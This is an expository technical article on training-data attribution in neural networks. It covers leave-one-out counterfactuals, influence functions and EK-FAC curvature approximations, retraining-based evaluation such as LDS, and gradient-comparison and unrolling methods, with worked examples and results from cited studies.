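# Training-data attribution in neural networks and its bias toward obvious features

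## What training-data attribution measures

Training-data attribution scores the examples a neural network learned from by how much each one contributed to a particular behaviour of the trained network. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) breaks any such method into a behaviour to explain, a unit of training data to score (usually a single example, but sometimes a word, a group of examples or a whole dataset), and a measure of influence that connects them. Researchers use the scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, to choose what to train on, and to argue about who deserves payment when a model draws on other people's work. They also use them to trace unwanted behaviour, such as harmful advice, to the texts the model learned it from.

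The highest-scoring training examples often share the words, style or format of the output under study. It is hard to tell from a list of these examples whether they contributed much to that output. Judging when such a list is wrong requires a clear idea of what the scores are supposed to measure.

### Loss, gradient and query

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) at each point in its training texts. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the *loss* is a penalty for giving the actual one a low probability, usually the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.7 when the actual token was given a probability of one half, and about 4.6 when it was given one in a hundred. The loss on a whole text is the sum or average of these penalties. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers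 that determine its behaviour) in many small steps, each intended to lower the loss on a small batch of examples.

The *gradient* gives the direction of the adjustment. It is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss on an example changes as that parameter changes. Most practical attribution methods compare gradients. Roughly, a training text gets a high score if a step that lowers the loss on that text would also lower the loss on the output under study.

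The *query* is the output, text or measured behaviour whose origin in the training data someone wants to find. It normally includes the model's answer as well as the user's question, and the quantity to explain is typically the loss on that answer. Whatever a researcher wants to explain has to be expressed as a number that the model's parameters determine. To study a model's cruelty, for example, a researcher must choose a number to represent cruelty, and that choice can go wrong in many ways.

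### Leaving one example out

What would the model do if this example had not been in the training set? Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, treat this counterfactual question as the principled way to formalise attribution, and most of the field agrees. *MAGIC* (2025) describes machine learning as a pipeline in which one chooses data, trains a model on them and evaluates the result; attribution is then the attempt to predict the evaluation directly from the choice of data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the influence of a training example z as a difference:

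influence of z = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z))

Here D is the training set, θ(D) is the set of parameters learned from it, and m is the measurement, such as the loss on the query. A large absolute value means a strong effect, but conventions for the sign differ. Deng and colleagues read a positive score as support for the behaviour, whereas Zhu and Cangelosi score the change in loss when an example gains weight, so a helpful example has a negative score.

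The direct way to compute the difference is *leave-one-out retraining*, which means training the model again from scratch with one example removed and measuring the result. Doing this for each of n examples takes n extra training runs. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a compact way of storing gradients, scores 2.2 million training examples for a language model with 7 billion parameters. Leave-one-out retraining on the same set would require training that model 2.2 million times. Influence functions, the best-known shortcut, estimate the effect from gradients and curvature instead.

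There is no single model that training without a given example would have produced, so even an unlimited budget for retraining could not find it. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that attribution should predict how the whole distribution of possible models shifts. In a small regression task, they found an example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A score based only on the average effect would not have captured that increase in variation.

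Experiments by Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, allow a rough estimate of how much randomness in training obscures the effect of one example. They trained small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 labelled pictures, and repeated the training on each half with different random seeds. For the median query, the variance from the seed was 3.43 times the variance from the choice of half. If the effects of single pictures add up, which is a simplification, the random spread between runs is about 200 times the effect of a typical picture. In their two experiments with text, which started from already trained models, the ratios were only 0.19 and 0.39, but the same arithmetic still puts the spread at some 20 to 50 times the effect of a typical example. A few unusual examples will stand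 out from this noise, but most will not without an enormous number of repeated runs.

### Testing scores by retraining

Researchers mostly check attribution on groups of examples. In a *retraining test*, they train the model again with chosen examples removed, replaced or reweighted, and measure how its behaviour changes. The simplest version is to remove the examples with the highest attribution scores and see whether the behaviour fades.

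The standard measure for comparing attribution methods is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. To compute it, researchers draw many random subsets of the training set, often each containing half of the examples. For each subset, they sum the method's scores for the examples in it to predict the model's output on a query. They then train a model on the subset, preferably several times with different seeds, and measure the actual output. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predictions and measurements, averaged over many queries. It is 1 if the two orderings agree completely, near 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

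To illustrate the calculation, suppose a training set holds four texts, A, B, C and D, and an attribution method gives them scores of 5, 3, 1 and −2 for some behaviour. The figures in the measured column are invented and show how strongly the behaviour appears after training on each pair of texts.

| Texts kept | Predicted (sum of scores) | Predicted rank | Measured after retraining | Measured rank |
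|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B and C | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 |
| A and D | 3 | 3 | 0.7 | 2 |
| C and D | −1 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |

The method put two subsets in the wrong order. With k subsets and rank differences d, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (k(k² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The correlation depends only on the order, so the scores need not be in the same units as the behaviour.

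Real scores are usually lower. Vary and colleagues report 0.464 for EK-FAC, a widely used influence-function method, on the small language model GPT-2, and reaching that score required averaging over ten models. Part of any shortfall comes from noise in the test itself. If λ is the ratio of seed variance to subset variance and each subset gets R training runs, the measured Pearson correlation is the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R). With the CIFAR-10 ratio of 3.43 and five runs per subset, a perfect method would score only about 0.77. Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the noise from as few as two runs per subset.

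Even so, this takes a lot of computation because it requires training many models, and nobody does it with a frontier language model. Park and colleagues think 100 to 500 models are enough for an estimate. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets and trained several models on each. The CIFAR-10 collection of Vary and colleagues contains 12,000 trained models, 40 for each of 300 subsets.

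The score is also built on the assumption that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a small case where sums of individual scores cannot capture the pattern: four of six subsets produce the behaviour and two do not. This can happen when, for example, the behaviour needs one text from A or B together with one from C or D. All four texts then matter equally, so every pair gets the same sum, but the pairs A–B and C–D do not produce the behaviour.

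LDS also scores the whole ranking, whereas a person inspecting results looks at the top ten. *LoRIF* provides some evidence that LDS reflects the quality of the top results too. On GPT-2, the gradient-based methods with a better LDS also did better on a test that takes an extra training step on the top-ranked examples and measures the effect on the query. But both tests score the effect on an output the researcher chose, and neither can show that it was the right one.

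### Cause, resemblance and shared fact

Here, a training text *caused* an output if leaving it out would have changed the output. It *resembles* the output if the two look alike. It *contains the same fact* if it states what the output states. A text can have any one of these properties without the others, but people easily confuse them when reading a list of high-scoring texts. Park and colleagues caution against judging attribution by eye because two images can look alike without one having much influence on how a model handles the other.

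A model may not need sentences that state a fact to answer a question about it correctly. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained models on Wikipedia and deleted every sentence that named both parties to a fact, such as Paris and France, along with sentences that named only one of them if that name was not too common. Accuracy on facts with decent support in the corpus fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The models evidently got many of their correct answers some other way, although the multiple-choice format lets a model do well by elimination and the filter will have missed some unusual spellings.

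Sindlinger and colleagues then took the facts that a model knew with the sentences in its training data but not without them, and looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores for each fact. Only 19% of these sentences named both parties, and 66% named just one. The 66% are not necessarily errors, because the deletion also removed many sentences with a single name, and those may well have been part of the cause. But the figures do rule out grading an attribution method by whether it finds texts that state the fact, as if that were the same as finding the cause.

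*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows how resemblance misleads when the behaviour is an attitude. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on a dataset in which half the examples voice warped opinions. Asked about getting revenge, the model advised using a black-market weapon and padded its answer with remarks about identity verification, privacy and freedom-of-speech law. The researchers then grouped by topic the training examples that influence functions ranked as most influential, and the topics included "legal terms" and "tax relief".

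One candidate from such a training set might be a harmless explanation of privacy law that shares many words with the model's answer. Another might be an opinion that a clumsy waiter should be humiliated, which mentions neither revenge nor the law. The legal vocabulary is a *surface feature*, a property visible in the text itself, like style, format or length. The contempt in the waiter text is a *subtle cause* if it changed the model's behaviour, because a reader who saw only that text would have no reason to connect it with weapons.

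### Three explanations of a surface match

Suppose the privacy text ranks first. One explanation is that leaving it out would hardly have changed the loss on the model's answer, but the method estimated the change wrongly because its approximation of retraining failed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws a general lesson from recent work in the field, that one should keep the target of attribution separate from the approximation used to estimate it. Under this explanation, only the approximation is wrong, and the remedy is a better one.

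A badly specified query would produce the same list even if the estimate had no error. The loss on the answer adds up a penalty for every token, and several of those tokens come from legal prose, so a text full of legal prose may really have made them more likely. The researcher wanted to know where the malice came from but measured the wording. Kowal and colleagues see this kind of problem in much current practice, because a single test example cannot capture a broad trait and pulls the scores toward texts with similar wording. More accurate curvature estimates would not help, since the query would still measure wording. The researcher has to change the measurement, for example by tracking a trait inside the model instead of the words of one reply.

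The surface feature may also have been the actual cause. Perhaps legal jargon accompanied bad advice so regularly in the fine-tuning data that the model learned to give bad advice whenever it writes in a legalistic tone. The privacy text may then have strengthened the tone that triggers the bad advice. In that case, the data needs to be fixed rather than the attribution method, and a "debiased" method that ranked the privacy text lower would hide the cause.

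The list of top-scoring texts looks the same in all of these cases, but retraining can distinguish them. A researcher would remove the texts with legal vocabulary, train again with several seeds, and measure both the loss on the original answer and the harmfulness of new answers to similar questions. If the loss doesn't change, the estimate was poor. If the loss rises but the advice remains just as harmful, the query was badly specified. If the advice becomes less harmful, the texts did contribute, though possibly not through their vocabulary. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a high score can come from a feature that merely occurs alongside the one a researcher has in mind. To test whether the vocabulary mattered, the researcher would put the texts back, rewritten in plain language with their content intact, and train once more. The removal has to cover the whole group of legal texts,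 since removing one among hundreds may have no measurable effect even if the vocabulary was responsible.

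## Influence functions, from the derivation to large language models

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how far a few odd observations can distort an estimate. Frank Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) is the standard reference for the idea, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into deep learning. To estimate the effect of removing a training example, one calculates how fast the trained parameters change when the example's weight changes by a tiny amount, then extrapolates to removal.

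### The derivation

The goal of training is to find the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε. The best parameters become a function of that weight:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0, θ(ε) is the ordinary trained model. At ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which is equivalent to leaving z out. Leave-one-out retraining therefore moves ε from 0 to −1/n, and the influence function predicts the result from the slope of θ(ε) at 0.

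The slope follows from the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum. For every ε,

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this with respect to ε and then set ε to 0. The first term changes only because the parameters move, and its rate of change is H · dθ/dε, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of R. The second term contributes ∇L(z, θ̂), since everything else in it carries a factor of ε. So

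H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and hence dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Parameters are hard to interpret, so the last step is to translate the result into an effect on a query q. By the chain rule, one multiplies by the gradient of the query's loss:

influence of z on the loss at q = −∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A negative value means that more weight on z lowers the loss on the query. Multiplying by −1/n gives the predicted effect of removing z.

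Without H⁻¹, the formula would only compare two gradients. The Hessian describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, and its inverse shrinks the parts of a gradient in sharply curved directions and enlarges those in flat ones. Koh and Liang think of this as resistance from the other training examples. Where the loss curves sharply, moving the parameters would raise the loss on the other examples, so one example cannot shift them far. They illustrate this with a simple classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian every training picture of a 7 appears to help the model recognise a given 7, and every 1 appears to hurt. With the Hessian, many of the 7s turn out to be harmful.

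### A mean of four numbers

Suppose the model is a single number θ, the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each is (x − θ)². The θ that minimises the average loss is the mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2, so θ changes by exactly −2.

For the influence estimate, the gradient of the loss on 10 is 2(θ − 10), which is −12 at θ = 4, and the Hessian is 2. So dθ/dε is −(−12)/2 = 6, and the predicted change in θ for a step of −1/4 in ε is −1.5.

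The missing half comes from extrapolating along a straight line when the true response is a curve. In this case one can write down the curve:

θ(ε) = 4 + 6ε / (1 + ε)

The influence estimate keeps 6ε and ignores the denominator. At ε = −1/4, the estimate is −1.5, but dividing by the denominator of 3/4 gives the correct change of −2. The 10 pulls the mean upwards and also supplies a quarter of the curvature, so removing it moves the mean further than the full Hessian implies. Koh and Liang's derivation initially accounts for this by adding ε times the second derivative of z's loss to the Hessian, then drops the term as negligible for small ε.

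For a mean of n numbers, the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with a million numbers the error is one part in a million. This ratio is the same for every number, so the ranking is correct even with four numbers. A correct ranking is not guaranteed for a neural network, but this particular error is tiny when one text is removed from millions. The bigger errors come from assumptions that hold for the mean but not for networks.

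### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, so there is only one optimum. It also assumes that training has reached that optimum.

Large networks usually have many settings of their parameters that fit the training data equally well. Moving between them leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in those directions is zero and H has no inverse. There is no single θ(ε) either, because retraining could end at any of these settings. In other directions the loss may curve downwards. The formula then divides by a negative number and can wrongly predict, for example, that giving a text more weight will make the model worse at that text. Finally, developers usually stop training before it converges, to save money or avoid overfitting. Retraining without one example would then change the model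 partly through further general learning unrelated to the example.

*Damping* deals with the missing inverse by adding a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so that H becomes H + λI. With λ = 0.1, the multiplier for a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.0001 falls from 10,000 to about 10, while the multiplier for a direction with curvature 10 barely changes. Koh and Liang used damping on a small image network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged. For the 100 most influential training images, their predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes in loss. They measured those changes by removing an image and continuing to train from the existing parameters, which gives changes that are easier to predict than those from retraining from scratch.

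Damping alone would have to be larger than the worst downward curvature, and so most later work also replaces the Hessian. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, write it as a sum, H = G + R. The *Gauss-Newton matrix* G is

G = average over examples of JᵀH_out J

where J says how the model's outputs respond to its parameters and H_out is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The remainder R contains the curvature of the network itself, weighted by how much the loss could still gain from changing the outputs. Dropping R amounts to treating the network as linear around its current parameters. For the usual losses G never has negative curvature, so G + λI always has an inverse. R is close to zero if the model fits its training data almost perfectly, or if the network is so wide that it behaves almost linearly. Otherwise dropping it throws away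 real information.

### What the estimate does approximate

These repairs produce an influence estimate for any network, but it is not obvious what the estimate means. In 2020, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates for neural networks often disagreed with leave-one-out retraining, and called the estimates fragile. Bae, Ng and colleagues investigated the cause of this disagreement in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022).

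"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" moves from retraining to the influence estimate in five steps and measures how much each step changes the model's outputs. The first step replaces retraining from scratch with continued training from the trained parameters (the warm-start gap). The second adds damping, which is equivalent to a penalty for moving away from those parameters (the proximity gap). The third removes the effect of longer training by replacing the training loss with an objective that the trained parameters already minimise, even though training had not converged (the non-convergence gap). The fourth approximates the response by a straight line (linearisation error), and the fifth computes the inverse only roughly (solver error).

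For logistic regression, where the assumptions hold, all five differences were small. For neural networks, the differences from the warm start, the damping and the unfinished training were the largest, and in most networks the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. In a two-layer language model, unfinished training contributed the most.

The objective that remains after the first three steps defines what Bae and colleagues call the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). With θˢ for the parameters at which training actually stopped, it is the θ that minimises

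(1/N) Σ D(outputs of θ on zᵢ, outputs of θˢ on zᵢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the finished model. With squared error or cross-entropy, minimising D is the same as training on the finished model's predictions instead of the true labels. When ε is negative, the whole expression describes pushing the finished model to do slightly worse on z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were.

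The influence formula with G + λI is the exact slope of this function at ε = 0. Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with actual changes in test loss for five networks trained on handwritten digits. These are the rank correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
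| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The PBRF column is good evidence that the estimates track a well-defined quantity. The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bae and colleagues removed 20 examples one at a time, and random differences between training runs usually obscure the effect of removing a single example.

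Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people thought they were estimating, and that this is good enough for jobs like finding mislabelled examples. That view has since become standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says the original form performs poorly in practice and introduces the PBRF as a classical remedy. *Steering by Influence* (2026) defends its use of the damped Gauss-Newton matrix by arguing that the matrix gives the exact influence for the PBRF.

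It is less clear that the PBRF is good enough for finding subtle causes. If a group of texts led a model to develop an internal mechanism it would not otherwise have had, a small change to the finished model, with its predictions held nearly fixed, may reveal very little about that. A more accurate inverse would not help, because the formula would still be approximating the PBRF. Bae and colleagues also found that linearisation error rises sharply as more examples are removed together, which adds to the error of influence functions in retraining tests that drop half of the data at once.

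### Computing the inverse with EK-FAC

The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Influence functions require only the product of the inverse with a gradient, not the inverse itself. One computes v = (G + λI)⁻¹∇L(q) once for each query, then takes the dot product of v with the gradient of each training example.

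Koh and Liang approximated this product with LiSSA, which starts from the query gradient and corrects it repeatedly, using curvature from small random batches of data. LiSSA can be slow. If the most sharply curved direction has 1,000 times the curvature of the flattest one, each correction removes about a thousandth of the remaining error in the flattest direction, so 1,000 corrections still leave about 37% of the original error there. The whole calculation must also be repeated for every query.

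*EK-FAC* (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) avoids the repetition by approximating G with a matrix that is easy to invert. It came from research on faster training. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights.

1. Ignore all curvature that links the weights of one layer to those of another. This leaves a separate block of G for each layer. The block for this layer has 4 million rows and columns, or 16 trillion entries.
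2. Split the block into two small matrices. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. If these two were statistically independent, the block would equal A ⊗ S, where A contains the average products of pairs of inputs, S contains the same for the output gradients, and ⊗ (the Kronecker product) multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. A and S have only 17 million entries between them.
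3. Find the eigenvectors of A and S, the directions in which each matrix only stretches or shrinks. Pairing each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of S gives 4 million directions in the space of the layer's weights. The simpler method, K-FAC, takes the curvature along each direction to be the product of the two matching eigenvalues.
4. Replace those products with measurements. Compute gradients on a sample of data, project them onto each of the 4 million directions, and average the squares. This is the eigenvalue correction.
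5. Express the query gradient in these directions, divide each component by its curvature plus λ, and convert the result back.

Step 4 matters because inputs and output gradients are often not independent. Suppose that along one direction, half of the examples have an input of 2 and an output gradient of 2, and the other half have 0 for both. The average square is 2 for each, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 2 × 2 = 4, but the true value is the average square of their product, which is 8. If instead large inputs always came with zero gradients, and large gradients with zero inputs, K-FAC would still give 4, but the true value would be 0. EK-FAC gets both cases right, but it cannot fix the choice of directions, which still comes from step 2.

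The gradients in steps 2 and 4 differ slightly from those used in training. To estimate G for a language model, one samples each next token from the model's own predictions and computes the gradient as if that token were correct.

### Language models with up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than about 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to apply them to four Anthropic language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt with a completion, and they estimated how training text affected the completion's log-probability. A positive score means that adding another copy of the text would make the completion more likely, and a score of 1 means it would become about 2.7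 times as likely.

Grosse and colleagues considered only the multilayer-perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so the gradient for a text is a sum over its tokens. The researchers fitted A and S as if the tokens were independent, but used the full summed gradients for the measurements in step 4. They set the damping in each layer to a tenth of the average curvature there.

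With EK-FAC, the inverse takes little compute, and most of the remaining work is computing the training gradients. Computing one for every text in the pretraining corpus costs as much as pretraining did, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars for models of the time, so repeating it for every query is impractical. They used two solutions. The first computes gradients only for texts that share words with the query, which biases the result. The second, *query batching*, works because a training text's gradient does not depend on the query. They prepared many queries in advance, kept all the vectors v in memory, and compared each training gradient with all of them before discarding it.

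The obstacle was memory, since each v is as large as the layers it covers. Grosse and colleagues compressed the part of v for each weight matrix into a matrix of rank 32, which can be stored as 32 pairs of vectors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this takes 160,000 numbers instead of 4 million. The compressed vectors gave almost the same scores as the full ones, and hundreds of queries fitted in memory together. The researchers could then search at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens. That was a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some texts that were more influential than any they found.

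They checked accuracy by comparing the scores with the PBRF, because retraining was infeasible. On small regression and image tasks, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did and better than a plain dot product of gradients. It was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several queries to process. The pattern was the same for five queries on the 810-million-parameter language model, although they could only approximate the PBRF at that size. They did not run this check on the three larger models. They also say they did not address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they ultimately wanted to understand.

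In this comparison, the top texts from EK-FAC on the 810-million-parameter model clearly shared tokens with the query, whereas the top texts from the plain dot product had no noticeable relation to it. EK-FAC also came closer to the PBRF, so a surface match is not in itself a reason to suspect that the curvature estimate was bad.

Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, a score is also a sum of contributions from each layer, and it can be split further by token. Grosse and colleagues noticed that texts whose score came almost entirely from a few tokens often appeared irrelevant to the query. They marked these texts as spurious and generally showed the highest-ranked text that passed the filter, so the examples in the main text are slightly cleaner than the raw rankings. They did not know whether the spurious texts were errors of the algorithm or real influences.

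Later work has tried the method on other models and tested some of its shortcuts. *Usable XAI* (2024) describes an implementation for open models with up to 13 billion parameters. It tested whether influence scores would rank a training text near the top when a fine-tuned model continued that text's first three sentences. Because the query began with those sentences, an ordinary text search might well pass the test too. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) addresses a limitation that Grosse and colleagues had acknowledged, that their scores covered pretraining but not fine-tuning. It also reports that leaving attention layers out of the calculation lowered accuracy from 0.612 to 0.523 in a tiny language model, a modest but not trivial loss. By 2025 Laura Ruis and colleagues had used EK-FAC on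 models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, so it has become a fairly normal tool at that scale.

### Does a better curvature estimate give better scores?

Computing the influence formula more exactly might not bring it closer to the effects of retraining if the formula approximates the wrong thing. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough for the full Hessian to be computed. They trained multilayer perceptrons on 1,617 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and measured the LDS by retraining on 100 random halves of the data with 50 seeds each, about 5,000 runs per setting.

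More accurate curvature did give higher scores. The full Hessian was about as good as the Gauss-Newton matrix or slightly better, and then came the Gauss-Newton matrix with separate layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC, in that order. The differences grew with the depth of the network and narrowed as training approached convergence. For a network with eight layers, the total fall in LDS from the full Hessian to K-FAC divides up as follows (a negative share means that the step slightly improved the score):

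| Simplification | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Separate layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Kronecker directions (EK-FAC) | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Products of eigenvalues (K-FAC) | 18% | 24% | 39% |

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues say that the last step, from EK-FAC to K-FAC, causes most of the error and most of the loss in attribution quality. That step does account for the largest part of the error in the curvature itself in most of their settings. In their table, however, each of the four steps causes a sizeable share of the loss in attribution quality at some stage, and the last step's share is never the largest. After 10 epochs, the largest loss came from the switch to the Gauss-Newton matrix, even though this switch makes the formula exact for the PBRF. Evidently, when a model is far from convergence,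 a method can match the PBRF better but predict the effects of retraining less well.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. The networks were tiny and included no transformers. Hong and colleagues also discarded directions with almost no curvature instead of using damping, so their inverse differs from the one people use in practice. Very wide networks may lose less from the Gauss-Newton step, because they behave more linearly.

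Hong and colleagues found that the directions EK-FAC uses drift away from the true ones as networks get deeper. This weakens Zhu and Cangelosi's argument that EK-FAC should be much more accurate than LiSSA on large models because it has no series of corrections to cut short. Their calculation assumes that EK-FAC finds the right directions and can be wrong only about the curvature along them. ASTRA, a method Andrew Wang and colleagues published in 2025, uses EK-FAC to speed up iterative corrections like those of LiSSA. According to Hong and colleagues, it needs fewer iterations and gives more accurate attributions than EK-FAC alone.

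The benefit of a better curvature estimate may also depend on how the scores are used. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the eigenvalue correction did not clearly improve attribution on GPT-2-type models, so they used plain K-FAC for their main experiments. They worked with compressed gradients and judged a method by whether its top-ranked sentences had a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a named fact. The LDS, by contrast, depends on the whole ranking.

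## Other ways to score training examples

An influence function uses one finished model and needs an estimate of the curvature of its loss. Some other methods compare gradients with a cruder correction for curvature or none, some follow the training run, and some learn the scores from how models trained on different subsets of the data behave. The methods that need the least compute compare texts without using training gradients. Every method gives each training example a score for a given query, so the outputs look interchangeable even though the scores estimate different things.

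### Comparing gradients

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, starts from a single training step. With plain gradient descent, a step on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on a query q by

−η ∇L(q, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

Adding up these changes over every step on z would give its total contribution, but this would require the parameters at every step. TracIn instead sums over a few *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different stages of training:

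score of z for q = Σ over checkpoints c of η_c ∇L(q, θ_c) · ∇L(z, θ_c)

TracIn does not require inverting a Hessian, and the model does not need to have converged. Most of the computation goes into one gradient per training example at each checkpoint. However, the sum does not account for what happens after each step. If the model would have learned the same thing from other texts later, leaving z out would change little, but z still gets full credit in the TracIn score.

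Developers mostly train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. These optimizers divide each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients usually are, so the raw gradient can point in quite a different direction from the actual training step. LESS, a method from Mengzhou Xia and colleagues (2024), corrects gradients with Adam's running estimates. It is designed to choose fine-tuning data for a target task, so the query is usually the average gradient of several examples of that task. To save space, LESS computes gradients only for LoRA weights, small matrices that developers can train in place of the full model. It still scores each step separately, as TracIn does.

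TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, corrects for curvature, but it first replaces the network with a simpler model. A small change to the trained parameters changes the network's output roughly in proportion to the output's gradient. TRAK treats this proportionality as exact, which turns the network into a linear model whose input features are gradients. The loss of this model is convex, so the influence formula suits it well.

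These features are too long to store, so TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that shortens it from perhaps a billion numbers to a few thousand. Dot products between the short vectors approximate those between the long ones. If φ(z) is the shortened gradient of z, and Φ is a table with one such row for each training example, the score is roughly

φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z)

The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian and is small enough to invert exactly. An extra factor lowers the score of examples that the model predicts confidently. Park and colleagues also average over several models to reduce the noise from any one training run. With k models, N training examples and n queries, the method requires k(N + n) gradients, according to *MAGIC*.

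Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combined these ideas in TrackStar. They applied it to a language model with 8 billion parameters and its whole pretraining corpus of 365 million texts. TrackStar turns each text into a vector in five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for all parameters except the token embeddings. For a query, only the tokens of the answer count.
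2. Divide each entry by the usual size of that parameter's gradient, which the optimiser already tracks. This stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the comparison.
3. Shorten the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a matrix like TRAK's ΦᵀΦ.
5. Scale the vector to length 1.

The score is the dot product of the two vectors. The shortened vectors for the corpus contain about 24 trillion numbers, compared with about 3 quintillion for the full gradients, and can be reused for any later query.

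The choice of R affects what the score measures. When Chang and colleagues computed R from training texts alone, the top results mostly had the same template as the queries, such as a sentence naming the country where something is located. They therefore gave the queries' gradients a weight of 90% or 99% in R, so that directions common to all the queries count for less. The score then reflects why the model named this particular country more than why it wrote a sentence of this form.

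Scaling the query's vector doesn't change the ranking for that query, but scaling the training vectors to the same length removes the advantage of texts with large gradients. This keeps the same few texts from topping every list. However, a text with a large gradient does move the model further, other things being equal, so a TrackStar score measures how well two gradients line up and no longer estimates how much the loss would change. Even so, the texts TrackStar ranked highest affected factual answers more than the top texts from earlier gradient methods.

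### Approximating the training run

*Unrolling* methods treat training as one long calculation and work out how a change to one step affects the later steps.

Suppose that removing z displaces the model by δ along a direction in parameter space where the loss has curvature h. The slope of the loss pulls the model back, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η reduces the displacement to (1 − ηh)δ. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining displacement, and almost none is left after 100 steps. With a curvature of 0.001, 99% of the displacement remains after the same number of steps.

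If z gives the model the same small push at each of K steps, the pushes add up to a displacement proportional to

η + η(1 − ηh) + η(1 − ηh)² + … + η(1 − ηh)^(K−1) = (1 − (1 − ηh)^K) / h

For a very long run, this approaches 1/h, the inverse curvature in the influence formula. An influence function in effect describes a run that continued until every direction had settled. After 1,000 steps, the direction with curvature 1 has settled, and both formulas give 1. For the flat direction, the unrolled formula gives about 95 and the influence formula gives 1,000. Damping shrinks the influence estimate similarly, but someone has to choose λ, whereas the learning rate and the number of steps determine the correction in the unrolled formula.

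SOURCE, the method of *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, applies this reasoning to real networks. It divides the training run into segments and assumes that the distributions of gradients and curvature stay constant within each segment. Each segment then needs only a calculation like the one above, using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. The experiments used six checkpoints, so SOURCE took roughly as much computation as six EK-FAC calculations.

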